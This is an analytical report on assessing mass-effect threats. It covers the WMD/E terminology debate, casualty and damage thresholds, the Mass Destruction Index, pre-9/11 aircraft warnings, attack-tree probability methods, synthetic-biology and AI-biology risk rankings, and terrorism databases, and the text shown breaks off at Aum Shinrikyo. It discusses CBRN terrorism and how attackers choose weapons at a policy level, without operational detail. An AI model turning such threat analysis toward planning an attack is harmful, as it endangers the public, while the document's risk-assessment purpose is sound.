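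Some of the most relevant American cases consequently fell outside the study. Timothy McVeigh was an American who used goods bought in America. In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax, which killed five people, made 17 others ill and closed a Senate office building for about three months. Estimates of the total cost exceed $1 billion. This was a very clear case of mass effect without mass killing, but the FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory in Maryland. The September 11 hijackers entered from abroad, so the part of the charge about people applied to them. But they seized aircraft that were already on domestic routes, so there was no weapon of mass effect for border inspectors to find.

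The members do not seem to have relied much on the new term. In a recommendation about intelligence, they switched from WME to WMD within a few lines, apparently meaning the same thing. Although the study was named after effects, they were largely worried about mass destruction in the older sense. They based their case for urgency on attacks that might cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, and Thomas told the council that they considered a nuclear explosion the greatest threat, though probably the least likely.

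The breadth of the term also weakened their recommendation that the president promise "swift, certain, and severe consequences" for any nation associated with a terrorist attack using WME. Since WME included explosives, this came close to promising severe retaliation against any government linked to a large car bomb. Foreign governments would know that no president was certain to carry out such a threat.

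*A Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategy for the 21st Century* (Mauroni, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in Syria. American leaders threatened and used force over the Syrian government's sarin, but they made no comparable effort to disarm it of chlorine, which is also a chemical weapon when used to kill. An adversary facing a future American threat over "chemical weapons" therefore has to guess which precedent applies. The contrast is somewhat overstated, because the American strikes of April 2018 followed the attack on Douma, which inspectors later attributed to chlorine. Even so, when a threat covers a broad category of weapons, the response to the mildest case limits the credibility of the whole threat.

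### Counting deaths

Defining weapons by their effects requires a way to measure those effects, and deaths are the obvious place to start. Carus, whose survey of WMD definitions covers the American disputes, compares the deaths that conventional and CBRN weapons have caused in war. Conventional weapons have killed far more people, so if total deaths made something a weapon of mass destruction, artillery and rifles would come first. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, by the usual estimate, out of some nine million military dead. Estimates for the two atomic bombs range from about 110,000 to 210,000 deaths, in a war that killed more than 60 million people.

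However, the total harm a weapon does depends on how often armies use it as well as on how much harm it does each time. Artillery killed millions because soldiers fired it for years along whole fronts, while each atomic bomb killed tens of thousands in one attack. The comparison is a good argument against treating conventional war as the lesser evil, but it is a weaker guide to what one attacker could do in one day, which threat assessors usually want to know.

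The alternative is to set a minimum number of deaths per attack. Analysts have proposed 25, 100 and 1,000 casualties as the threshold for a mass-casualty attack. Which attacks qualify depends heavily on the threshold and on whether "casualties" includes the injured, as it normally does in military and medical use. The table applies the three thresholds to five attacks.

| Attack | Deaths | Thresholds met by deaths alone | Thresholds met with the injured included |
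|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway, sarin, 1995 | 14 | None | 25, 100 and 1,000 |
| Nice seafront, lorry, 2016 | 86 | 25 | 25 and 100 |
| Oklahoma City, bomb, 1995 | 168 | 25 and 100 | 25 and 100 |
| Madrid trains, bombs, 2004 | About 190 | 25 and 100 | 25, 100 and 1,000 |
| September 11, airliners, 2001 | Close to 3,000 | 25, 100 and 1,000 | 25, 100 and 1,000 |

A threshold of 1,000 deaths leaves only September 11, so assessors have almost no cases to learn from. A threshold of 25 deaths leaves plenty of cases, but most are bombings and shootings that police forces already prepare for, so the category no longer singles out exceptional attacks. A compromise threshold of 100 deaths includes the Oklahoma City bombing but excludes the lorry attack in Nice, although few people would say that the two attacks differed in kind.

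The Tokyo attack moves from the bottom of the table to the top when the injured are included. Many people who went to hospital that day had mild symptoms or none, so the number of injured partly measures how many were frightened. Including them may be appropriate for measuring psychological effect, but it is misleading for measuring destruction.

All of these figures also come from attacks that have already happened. When an official has to judge a weapon by what it could do, almost any weapon passes a threshold if he assumes a dense enough crowd.

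### Counting disruption

Economic and psychological damage is even harder to count. The cost of September 11 runs to tens of billions of dollars if an analyst counts insured losses, and to trillions if the analyst includes the wars that followed. Neither figure is wrong, because they measure different things. Fear has no agreed unit, so although surveys can record how many people avoid flying after an attack, analysts cannot use them to weigh that fear against deaths.

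Much disruption also comes from the response to an attack. The US government grounded civil aviation after the 2001 hijackings, and officials closed the Senate building until they were sure it was clean. These decisions may have been sensible, but they made the size of the effect depend partly on the victims. If weapons are defined by their effect, the same weapon would count as a lesser one when used against a government that stayed calm, which is odd for a definition. This dependence on the response also gives an attacker a reason to aim for panic.

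One way to limit the problem is to leave out effects that nobody can count and set separate thresholds for the rest. California did this in a 2025 law on frontier AI, which covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law leaves out psychological harm and does not convert dollars into lives. The thresholds are arbitrary, but companies can understand what they mean.

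### The Mass Destruction Index

The Mass Destruction Index is a more ambitious attempt to measure destructiveness. Instead of setting a minimum, it gives every attack a score:

$$\text{Mass Destruction Index} = \frac{\text{casualties}}{\text{area of the target}}$$

The results are startling.

| Attack | Index |
|---|---|
| Gas attack at Ypres, First World War | 1.25 |
| Atomic bomb on Hiroshima, 1945 | 34 |
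| Atomic bomb on Nagasaki, 1945 | 44 |
| Suicide bombing in Tel Aviv, 2001 | 47 |
| World Trade Center, 2001 | 113 |

The scores appear to be in thousands of casualties per square mile. An early American estimate of 135,000 dead and injured at Hiroshima, over about four square miles, gives a score of 34. About 2,800 deaths on the World Trade Center's 16 acres, or a fortieth of a square mile, gives 112, very close to the published score. If this reconstruction is right, the Hiroshima score includes the injured while the World Trade Center score covers only the dead, so the two are not strictly comparable. Using the same measure for both would make the World Trade Center's score higher still relative to Hiroshima's.

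The index's creators distrusted its ranking, which puts a suicide bomber who struck a single crowd above the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The problem is that the index divides by area. A bomb that kills or injures 150 people in a crowd covering two acres scores 48, which is more than Nagasaki. If an analyst decides that the target was really the surrounding 20 acres, the same attack scores less than 5, far below Hiroshima.

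Dividing by area also removes what makes a nuclear weapon so terrible, the size of the area it can destroy. A bomb that flattened ten square miles would score the same as one that flattened one square mile if both areas were equally densely populated, although it would cause ten times as many casualties. A larger bomb could even score lower, because its blast would reach thinly populated suburbs.

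The index mostly measures how crowded the target was, which is of some use for identifying places that need protection. But the World Trade Center scored highest because thousands of people worked on many floors above a small plot, so its score does not show whether an airliner is a more destructive weapon than an atomic bomb.

### The arguments over the term

Carus's main practical objection is that WMD/E did not correspond to any clear mission, a problem that even a perfect measure of effects would not solve. The Defense Department had already struggled to assign responsibility when its definition covered only CBRN weapons and high explosives. Adding "effect" made the job too broad for any single command to do well, because it now included protecting banks, which takes programmers and the cooperation of private companies, and railways, which takes guards and engineers.

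He also objects that the term conflicts with the meaning of WMD in treaties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons or "any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit, but it does not define the phrase. Governments have generally read it in light of the 1948 UN list. If the United States officially classed disruptive means with WMD, another government could argue that a satellite able to jam communications breaks the treaty, or could use the loose American definition to excuse its own. The Joint Chiefs wrote "or effect", which arguably left the meaning of WMD unchanged, but an abbreviation like WMD/E makes it easy to treat the two as one category.

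Mauroni (2013) goes further in *Discarding the Cold War WMD Construct*, arguing that WMD was properly a term for arms control diplomats, and that military leaders and counter-terrorism analysts should never have adopted it for operations. On this view, the officials who added "effect" were trying to fix a term that had never suited their work.

The best argument for the term is that many CBRN attacks cause little destruction. Experts expect a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, to kill few people beyond those caught in the blast. Its main effects would be fear, a long clean-up and perhaps the abandonment of part of a city. When her task force began, Thomas told Nextgov that such an attack might not kill many people but could do "a great deal of psychological, economic ... damage". The anthrax letters had already shown this. A planner who thought only about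 mass killing would have ranked them with an ordinary shooting and been unprepared for the closed buildings and the contaminated post.

Supporters could add that the term directed attention to means that nobody had built as weapons, such as airliners.

These are good reasons to study disruption but much weaker reasons to invent a class of weapon for it. British officials, for instance, score economic damage and other harms when they assess the impact of an attack, and they can do this for a dirty bomb or a cyber attack without deciding whether either belongs with nuclear weapons. Carus's objections do not apply to such a score, because it does not assign anyone a mission or change the meaning of any treaty. The term "weapons of mass effect" was useful for reminding planners about disruption, but it was a bad way to divide up their work.

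### Disappearance and later proposals

The term began to fade almost as soon as the task force had reported. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *National Military Strategy to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2006), published the following month, uses the older phrase without "or effect" in its title and opening. In 2009 the Defense Department returned to defining WMD as CBRN weapons, which made disruption even harder to include. The Joint Chiefs' next general strategy, issued in 2011, did not use the term WMD/E.

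By then the US military also had a dedicated organisation for attacks on computer networks, Cyber Command, which had started work in 2010. Officials who worried about digital disruption therefore no longer needed to liken it to nuclear weapons to get attention and money. This may have helped to end the term's use, although the objections to it were already strong enough to do so.

Newer technologies have raised the underlying question again. In their 2021 article, Mauroni and colleagues call for a debate about which emerging weapons should count as WMD. Their candidates are a cyber weapon that spreads out of control and damages industrial systems worldwide, nanotechnology-based aerosols that fall outside existing chemical weapons rules, and armed swarms of autonomous drones. They also ask whether WMD is still a useful term, and mention "weapons of mass effect" among the possible alternatives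 or supplements. Carus is one of the four authors, but this does not mean he had changed his mind, since the four say their own answers to these questions differ.

The case for counting cyber weapons rests almost entirely on disruption. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. That would meet any sensible economic threshold, but no deaths have been firmly linked to the attack, so it fits the 2004 wording well and the 1948 wording badly. Calling NotPetya a weapon of mass destruction would do little to prevent another such attack, because governments cannot find malware with the border inspections and export licences they use against chemical and nuclear programmes.

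Drone swarms have a stronger claim because they could kill many people directly. Mauroni and colleagues worry that a swarm's AI is brittle and easily fooled, so the swarm might attack the wrong people on a large scale. But a swarm has no natural minimum size. Ten armed drones are plainly a conventional weapon, while ten thousand might kill as many people as a chemical attack, so anyone banning the larger swarm would have to choose a number in between. Many small drones are also ordinary commercial products, so an inspector who found a warehouse full of them might be unable to tell whether they were meant for attacks or deliveries.

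The same article gives a reason to be cautious about adding anything to the category. Carus had found that the US government was using 20 definitions of WMD. Using the broader definitions, the Justice Department and the FBI speak of WMD threats when someone tries to make an improvised explosive or ricin, which is often no more than a mash of castor beans. Mauroni and colleagues say that neither could plausibly cause mass casualties, and that such talk may confuse members of Congress about what the government fears. Policymakers who add cyber weapons and drones will have the same problem unless they also say how large an attack must be to count.

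## Finding the ways a technology could be turned to harm

An assessor can look for harmful uses of a technology without first settling whether to call it a weapon. But almost anything can hurt somebody, so the assessor has to find the few misuses that matter among the thousands that do not. Before September 2001, several American officials had thought of a suicide attack with an aircraft, but no agency worked out what one would require or how to detect preparations for it.

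### Early warnings about aircraft

The 9/11 Commission collected the earlier plots and warnings. In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner. The hijackers probably planned to destroy it in the air above Paris, though they may have wanted to fly it into the Eiffel Tower. Early in 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies heard that some Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. A month later they circulated a report of a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. The agencies could not corroborate either report.

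Some officials came up with the idea themselves. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, had worried about attacks using aircraft since at least the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. In 1998 he ran a paper exercise in which terrorists flew a stolen business jet at Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president to say when they could shoot, and had no mechanism for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear answer. Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

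The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came closest in August 1999, when its intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways Osama bin Laden might use a hijacked aircraft. The analysts called this "an option of last resort" and thought it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of the jailed Egyptian cleric Omar Abdel Rahman and other prisoners.

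These analysts had imagined the right attack but assumed that the hijackers would want to trade hostages for prisoners. Killing everyone on board would not serve that goal, but it makes sense for hijackers who want to kill as many Americans as possible. The assumption had some basis, since an intelligence briefing for President Clinton in December 1998 had described a hijacking plan aimed at freeing Rahman. But the intelligence agencies had warned in a joint estimate in 1995 that the World Trade Center bombers wanted to kill a lot of people, rather than achieve a more traditional political goal.

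### What the Counterterrorist Center did not do

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies spent decades developing methods for anticipating a surprise attack, mostly by the Soviet Union. The 9/11 Commission found that nearly all of these methods shared four elements: imagining how an enemy might attack, identifying indicators of the most dangerous possibilities, collecting intelligence on those indicators, and building defences. By the late 1990s the CIA's Counterterrorist Center was responsible for warning of terrorist attacks. The table compares the four elements with what officials did about aircraft.

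| Element | Before September 11 | What the work might have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine the attack | The Center did not analyse how an enemy might use an aircraft as a weapon | The plotters' main constraint, which was finding somebody who could fly a large jet and was willing to die |
| Identify indicators | The Center drew up none for this kind of attack | A watch for suspected terrorists who trained on large jets or tried to buy advanced flight simulators |
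| Collect intelligence on them | The Center did not propose looking for such signs, and the intelligence agencies did not require it | Attention to an FBI report of July 2001 about possible terrorists training in Arizona, and to the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui that August |
| Build defences | Neither the intelligence agencies nor aviation experts studied the aviation system's defences as a whole | Stronger cockpit doors, air marshals on domestic flights and crews warned about a new kind of hijacking |

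An indicator is useful only if somebody has decided in advance what it would mean. In late August 2001, the CIA's director received a briefing on Moussaoui's arrest titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on the warning system, because nobody had worked out that a plot with aircraft would need pilots.

The Commission found one important exception to this neglect: analysts had regularly applied the methods to al Qaeda's work on CBRN weapons. The official who headed the Center's analysis until 1999 took alarms about catastrophic terrorism to be about chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, and played down even those. To anyone who equated catastrophe with CBRN, a hijacking would have seemed like ordinary terrorism that didn't need the special methods. The Center also had little time to use the methods because most of its 30 to 40 analysts worked on collection issues.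 It set up a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September.

The Commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". This is fair, but it does not show that they would have worked. The Commission's members believed that analysis from the enemy's point of view would soon have identified the need for pilots, but knowing how the attack happened probably made that conclusion easier to reach. Flight training is also a weak indicator on its own, since nearly everyone who learns to fly is innocent.

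### Starting from the harm or from the technology

Assessors search for misuses in two directions. In a backward search, the assessor starts with a feared harm, such as thousands of deaths in an office building, and asks what could cause it, then what each cause would require, and so on until the answers are things an attacker could plausibly obtain. In a forward search, the assessor starts with a technology and asks what it lets people do, then who could be hurt.

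A backward search starts from a harm and looks for anything that could cause it, so it can find an airliner as easily as a bomb. It also turns up constraints, such as the need for a pilot, and easier routes to the same harm. But it depends on the assessor knowing which harms to fear and what attackers want. The FAA's analysts assumed that a hijacker would want to negotiate, so they dismissed suicide hijackings like those of September 11. The assessor also can't work back to a means he has never heard of.

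A forward search is better at finding new dangers, because someone who understands a technology may notice a harmful use that no terrorist has thought of yet. It suits scientists reviewing a new field and AI developers preparing a release, who know the technology much better than they know terrorists. But they may not ask whether anyone wants to cause the harm, or whether an attacker already has an easier way to do it.

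The experts may also overrate what their technology can do. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 critique, calls it a myth that synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, is removing the need for skill and so making misuse easier for terrorists. It traces the claim partly to the field's founders. One of them, Drew Endy, was campaigning for political and financial support when he stressed that controlling the spread of the technology would probably be impossible. An assessor who accepts a founder's promise that anyone will soon be able to use a technology can easily conclude that terrorists will use it.

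It seems sensible to work forward from the technology to find possible misuses, then backward from each harm to see whether the technology makes much difference. An engineer reviewing airliners would quickly see that one could destroy a building. Working backward from that harm would then show that the attacker needs a pilot, which an intelligence service can look for.

### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram that works backward from the attacker's goal. The goal goes at the top, with the ways of achieving it below and the steps each way requires below those. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey of such diagrams, credits the idea to Weiss, who called them threat logic trees, and says that Schneier, Salter and Moore popularised them. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) explained the method to programmers using the example of breaking into a safe. An OR node joins alternatives,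 any one of which is enough, while an AND node joins steps that are all necessary, so failure at any one of them stops the attack.

Suppose that an attack needs step A and either B or C. The chances of success are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and the steps are independent, so success at one does not change the chances at the others. An attacker who tries both B and C fails at both with a chance of 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. The chance of succeeding at one or both is therefore 0.44, and the chance of the whole attack succeeding is:

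$$P = 0.5 \times [1 - (1 - 0.3)(1 - 0.2)] = 0.22$$

Suppose a new tool raises the chance of succeeding at C to 0.6. The chance of succeeding at B or C rises to 0.72, and the overall chance of success rises to 0.36. The tool raises the overall chance much less for an attacker who is likely to fail at A.

| Chance of A | Total without the tool | Total with the tool | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
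| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.014 | 1.64 |

The ratio is the same in both rows, but the absolute gain in the second is a tenth as large. In a thousand attempts, the tool would add 140 successful attacks in the first case and 14 in the second. An assessor who reported only that the tool makes success 64% more likely would be accurate in both cases but would hide this difference.

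When A is that hard, even a tool that made C certain could raise the total to only 0.05. The assessor should therefore find the hardest necessary step and ask whether the technology helps with it. This matters particularly for general-purpose technologies, because they may help with several steps. If the tool also raised A from 0.05 to 0.5, the total would go from 0.022 to 0.36, a sixteenfold increase.

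These results depend on assumptions that are often wrong. An attacker may have the time or money to try only one of the alternatives, and would then choose the more promising one. *ATM* (2023), a paper on measuring attack trees, lists this maximum chance of success among the typical measures. In the example, the attacker would choose B without the tool and C with it, so the overall chance of success would double from 0.15 to 0.30.

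The independence assumption is a bigger problem. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) notes that analysts need extra assumptions of this kind, or different methods, to calculate probabilities from a tree. People who are good at one step are often good at the others. Suppose half of all attackers are experts, with a 0.9 chance at A and a 0.8 chance at B or C, and the other half are beginners, with chances of 0.1 and 0.08. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.44, but the average chance of a successful attack is about 0.36 instead of 0.22. Nearly all the successes come from the experts, so the assessor also has to judge who the attackers are likely to be.

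A tree can also be incomplete. Leaving out an alternative makes the attack look harder than it is, and leaving out a necessary step makes it look easier. Schneier recommends having other people add to the tree, over months if necessary, but admits that an attack may still be missing. He also found that drawing the tree often moved attention away from the part people were worried about. For example, users of one e-mail encryption program argued over key length, although a snoop had much easier ways to read their messages than breaking the encryption.

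### Ranking the misuses of synthetic biology

An attack tree is practical for a safe or an e-mail program, but a whole field of science has too many possible misuses to draw in one. In 2016 the US Defense Department and other agencies asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to assess the possible misuses of synthetic biology. The resulting report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), is a forward search that ranks the possible misuses instead of calculating their probabilities.

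The committee ranked capabilities, such as re-creating a known virus, and not technologies, such as a particular gene-editing tool. Denton (2018), in *NASEM Report*, an account of the launch briefing, considers this perhaps the most influential part of the work. The same tool can serve many purposes, most of them beneficial, so a rating for the tool would tell a defence planner very little. The committee judged each capability on four factors:

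- **Usability of the technology:** how feasible the work is with existing methods.
- **Usability as a weapon:** whether the result would work as a weapon, including its delivery.
- **Requirements of actors:** the expertise and resources that an attacker would need.
- **Potential for mitigation:** how far governments could prevent an attack, limit its effects or trace the attacker.

The committee then ranked the capabilities. Re-creating known disease-causing viruses was in the top group. Creating entirely new pathogens ranked near the bottom because it posed major scientific difficulties. Gene drives, which spread a genetic trait through a population, ranked last for use against humans because the trait would take generations to spread.

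The ranking relied on judgement, not a formula for combining the factors. According to Denton, one capability in the top group caused only medium concern on its usability as a weapon and on the requirements of actors. It ranked so high largely because it was novel and existing defences might not cope with it. This result makes more sense as advice to a defence department on where to improve its defences than as the result of an attack tree, where a weapon that probably does not work lowers the chance of the whole attack however poor the defences are. The ranking is only relative, so even the top capability could be very unlikely to cause an attack.

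The committee also listed the bottlenecks on each capability and the scientific developments that might remove them. These developments serve as indicators of technical progress, but they are not evidence about a particular attacker. DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger (2024), in *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, checked some of them six years later. Imperiale had chaired the committee and DiEuliis had served on it. The three found that research on the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body, had overcome several of the bottlenecks. This might make the technology more usable, but the obstacles to using it as a weapon could remain. Because these factors are separate, a reviewer can raise one rating without assuming that the overall danger has grown.

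DiEuliis and colleagues thought the framework was probably still sufficient for technologies that affect conventional biological agents, but less useful where the harm is economic or to broader national security. They also criticised it and similar frameworks for leaving out a technology's benefits. Officials can use a ranking of dangers to decide what to watch, but they also need to know the benefits before they restrict anything.

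A later committee used the same framework to examine AI tools trained on biological data. Its report, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), says it is not intended as a threat assessment, because the committee studied technical capabilities without using classified information. It adds that a formal risk assessment would also have to consider intent. The committee largely excluded general chatbots, although an attacker could use one alongside the specialised tools.

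Its findings also show how quickly a forward search can become outdated. In March 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) reported the committee's conclusion that no available tool of this kind could design a completely new virus. That September, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using AI models to design working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had used a known virus as a template, so their result did not plainly contradict the committee's conclusion, but it was the kind of development the committee had advised the government to monitor.

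### Long lists, old attacks and hindsight

A search for misuses easily produces more scenarios than anyone can use. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that warnings about al Qaeda and other terrorist threats numbered in the tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands. One more warning about a suicide hijacking would have been hard to notice. Officials also have a reason to keep adding scenarios, because they may get blamed for leaving out the one that happens.

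Assessors usually rank the possible harms they identify. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a 2026 study, used the Delphi method of structured expert surveys to rank a set of hypothetical biological threats. Participants tended to be most concerned about naturally occurring pathogens, then accidental releases, then deliberate ones. The ranking is a useful corrective for assessors who focus on attackers, although it measures experts' concern rather than the frequency of attacks.

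Analysts can also use Schneier's attack trees to shorten the list by ignoring attacks that cost more than the attacker would gain. This works for a safe, but much less well for repurposed technologies, because many of their misuses are cheap. The remaining scenarios need indicators and someone responsible for watching them, or the ranking will have no practical effect.

Officials also tend to prepare for the last attack. After an airliner exploded off New York in 1996, President Clinton set up a commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore. Its report concentrated on bombs placed aboard aircraft, as in the plot uncovered in the Philippines in 1995. Investigators later concluded that the 1996 explosion had been an accident. The work was still worth doing, since bombs were a real danger and the commission also criticised the lax screening of passengers. But after months of study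 by the best available experts, the report did not mention suicide hijackings, in which the aircraft itself is the weapon.

The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Report of the Future of Terrorism Task Force* (2007) admitted to "a tendency to fight yesterday's wars" and warned that attackers move elsewhere when governments protect one target. Schneier illustrates this effect with an imaginary safe. The cheapest way in without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner raises the cost of the bribe to $80,000, the thief switches to another method that costs $60,000. Adding $60,000 to the cost of bribery therefore makes the safe only $40,000 more expensive to get into.

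The task force recommended an office that would study future threats and use red teams, groups that plan as the enemy would, to find ways around existing defences. This is a good remedy for a lack of imagination, but Clarke's exercise and NORAD's abandoned scenario suggest that this lack was only part of the problem. A red team's findings also need to go to someone who has the authority to change the defences and must respond.

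Lists of dangerous biological agents are also based on known dangers. The National Academies said in 2018 that such lists would be insufficient for managing the risks of synthetic biology. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, a 2026 paper, describes a growing consensus that advances in biotechnology have fundamentally altered the assumptions behind such lists. The 2018 committee recommended looking for better strategies but still saw some merit in controlling access to physical materials.

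Hindsight distorts the lessons that assessors take from past failures. The 9/11 Commission quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. The warnings about aircraft look like a pattern partly because the Commission picked them out of an enormous number of others when it already knew what had happened. The Commission tried to correct for this by asking whether each insight would have been meaningful at the time, given what people could reasonably have known.

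Assessors can make that question easier to answer by writing down and dating their scenarios, indicators and estimates in advance. The 2018 committee listed the developments to monitor, so its members could later check what had changed. The record should also include false alarms, or investigators will overrate any indicators that happened to precede an attack.

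## Judging which attackers would use it

A possible misuse matters only if somebody is willing and able to carry it out. After listing possible misuses, assessors therefore consider which means each likely attacker would choose. The record of past attacks helps a good deal, because for fifty years most terrorists have relied on the same few weapons.

### Matching attackers to means

Attackers' skill, money, time and need for secrecy limit what they can do, and their aims determine which of the remaining options they would want. One person with a few thousand dollars cannot run a laboratory. A rich group might manage it, but may still prefer something simpler, because every recruit and unusual purchase gives the police another chance to notice. If the group also wants to govern the people it lives among, it may avoid a weapon that would horrify them. In 1999, aviation analysts dismissed the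 threat of suicide hijackings because they misjudged what attackers wanted.

Most attackers have little money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws on a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The woman who stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 spent at most about $75. Planning is often short too. In an American dataset of terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016, a quarter of the plots took at most 20 days, half took at most about 95 days, and 98% took at most three years. These figures are rough because only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable dates.

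An attacker with a small budget and a few weeks has reason to use whatever is at hand. He knows that a knife or a gun works, he needs little practice, and buying a knife reveals nothing about him. If his attack fails, he may go to prison without having hurt anybody. The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman has long argued that terrorists, though politically radical, are conservative in their operations. Organisations may also copy one another, which is how institutional theory would explain the pattern examined in *The Tendency of Terrorist Organizations to Explosive Attacks*.

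The few attackers who try to build special weapons usually have an aim that ordinary weapons do not serve. A leader who preaches the end of the world may want a weapon that fits the prophecy. Insurgents may want to drive soldiers out of trenches. Some attackers want to spread fear with a poison, whether or not it kills many people.

### What terrorists have used

The largest public record of terrorist attacks is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD). START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles it from open sources. It holds more than 200,000 cases from 1970 to 2020, according to START's *About GTD*.

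*Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) sorts 168,003 attacks up to 2019 by weapon. Attackers used explosives in 49% of them and firearms in 27%. The attacks killed 339,435 people, an average of about two per attack, and explosives and firearms together accounted for 67% of those deaths. CBRN weapons appeared in only 0.2% of attacks, or roughly 340.

Tin and colleagues nevertheless stress that CBRN weapons can cause mass casualties, because chemical attacks injured an average of nearly 50 people each, against about three for all attacks. That average is far above the toll of a typical chemical attack, in large part because it includes Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, which injured 5,500 people according to *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*. Spread over 340 attacks, those injuries add 16 to the average, about a third of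 it.

Which weapons kill the most people in a country depends partly on what attackers can easily get. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) counts 286 people killed by terrorists in the United States between 2015 and 2019. Only 27% of the attacks involved firearms, but those attacks accounted for 95% of the deaths. Guns are harder to obtain in Western Europe, where nine attacks in 2019 each killed or injured at least four people. Five involved knives, two involved vehicles and two involved firearms, though nobody fired a shot in one of the firearms cases. Nine attacks are too few to prove much, but they fit the idea that attackers use the deadliest weapon they can easily get.

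Between 1970 and 2014, 40% of firearm attacks in the United States killed somebody, compared with 4% of other attacks. Part of this difference comes from the attackers' aims rather than their weapons. START points out that people who use arson or explosives may only want to destroy property.

The GTD includes only attacks that at least one reliable outlet has reported, so it undercounts attacks in places such as Syria and Yemen, where independent reporting is scarce. People also disagree about what counts as terrorism, as Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* explains. Most importantly for this question, the GTD records only attacks, so it cannot show how many people set out to make a special weapon and gave up.

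### How far CBRN plots got

START keeps a separate database that covers some of those failures. It began as POICN, which includes ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" (START, *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database*). *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the updated version, which has 593 events and runs to June 2024.

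| How far the attackers got | Events |
|---|---|
| All recorded events | 593 |
| Stopped short of an attack | 309 |
| Attacked or tried to | 284 |
| Appear to have injured somebody with the agent | 159 |
| Known to have killed somebody with the agent | 65 |

CBRN agents killed at least 546 people in these attacks over 35 years, far fewer than died on September 11. The database records at least 5,845 people injured, which is lower than some counts for the Tokyo attack alone, so injury totals from different sources are not comparable. The "success" rate that Binder's report gives for each ideology is only the share of events that reached an attempted attack, whether or not anyone was hurt. By that measure, anti-abortion extremists had a 100% success rate.

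Most of the attackers used simple means. Chemicals were used in 83.5% of the attacks. Only 28 attacks involved a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have used toxins rather than living organisms. The last radiological attack in the database was in 2009. None of the attackers used a nuclear weapon, although 3% of all events involved attempts to get nuclear material.

Binder concludes that these attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. The evidence is patchy, because a companion database of 541 individuals has no information on the education of 393. The database also gives reason not to rely on ignorance as a safeguard. Twelve people in it carried out plots that each killed at least five people, 203 in all. Their motives were criminal rather than ideological, and only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education.

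At least 43% of the attacks took place in or near an active insurgency, where fighters may have land, workshops and time. The number of attacks has risen and fallen with the activity of particular groups, including Aum in the early 1990s, al Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. According to *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, chemical incidents peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021. Binder says that every attack recorded since 2021 has been in Ukraine or Russia.

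Abandoned plots give the most direct evidence about how attackers choose weapons. Plotters are known to have dropped a CBRN plan in 32 cases, and in 12 of those they went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plan, failed to get a bomb onto an airliner, and returned to a chemical plan before the authorities stopped it. An assessor who treated the cell only as a chemical threat would have missed the bomb plot.

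The share of CBRN plots that lead to an attack is probably lower than the table's figure of nearly half. The table omits plots that stayed hidden, and it rarely includes people who briefly considered poison before choosing a knife. Which plots become known also depends on police and courts. Binder thinks the number of plots that stopped short of an attack rises and falls with enforcement efforts, and that American cases dominate the database of individuals mainly because American courts are unusually open.

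### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had nearly everything that most attackers lack. The yoga teacher Shoko Asahara founded it in the 1980s, and by 1995 it had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan, more than a thousand of whom lived in its communes. It owned land and businesses, and the police were wary of investigating it because it was a legally recognised religion. Its recruits included university-trained scientists, one of whom, an organic chemist, led the work on sarin.

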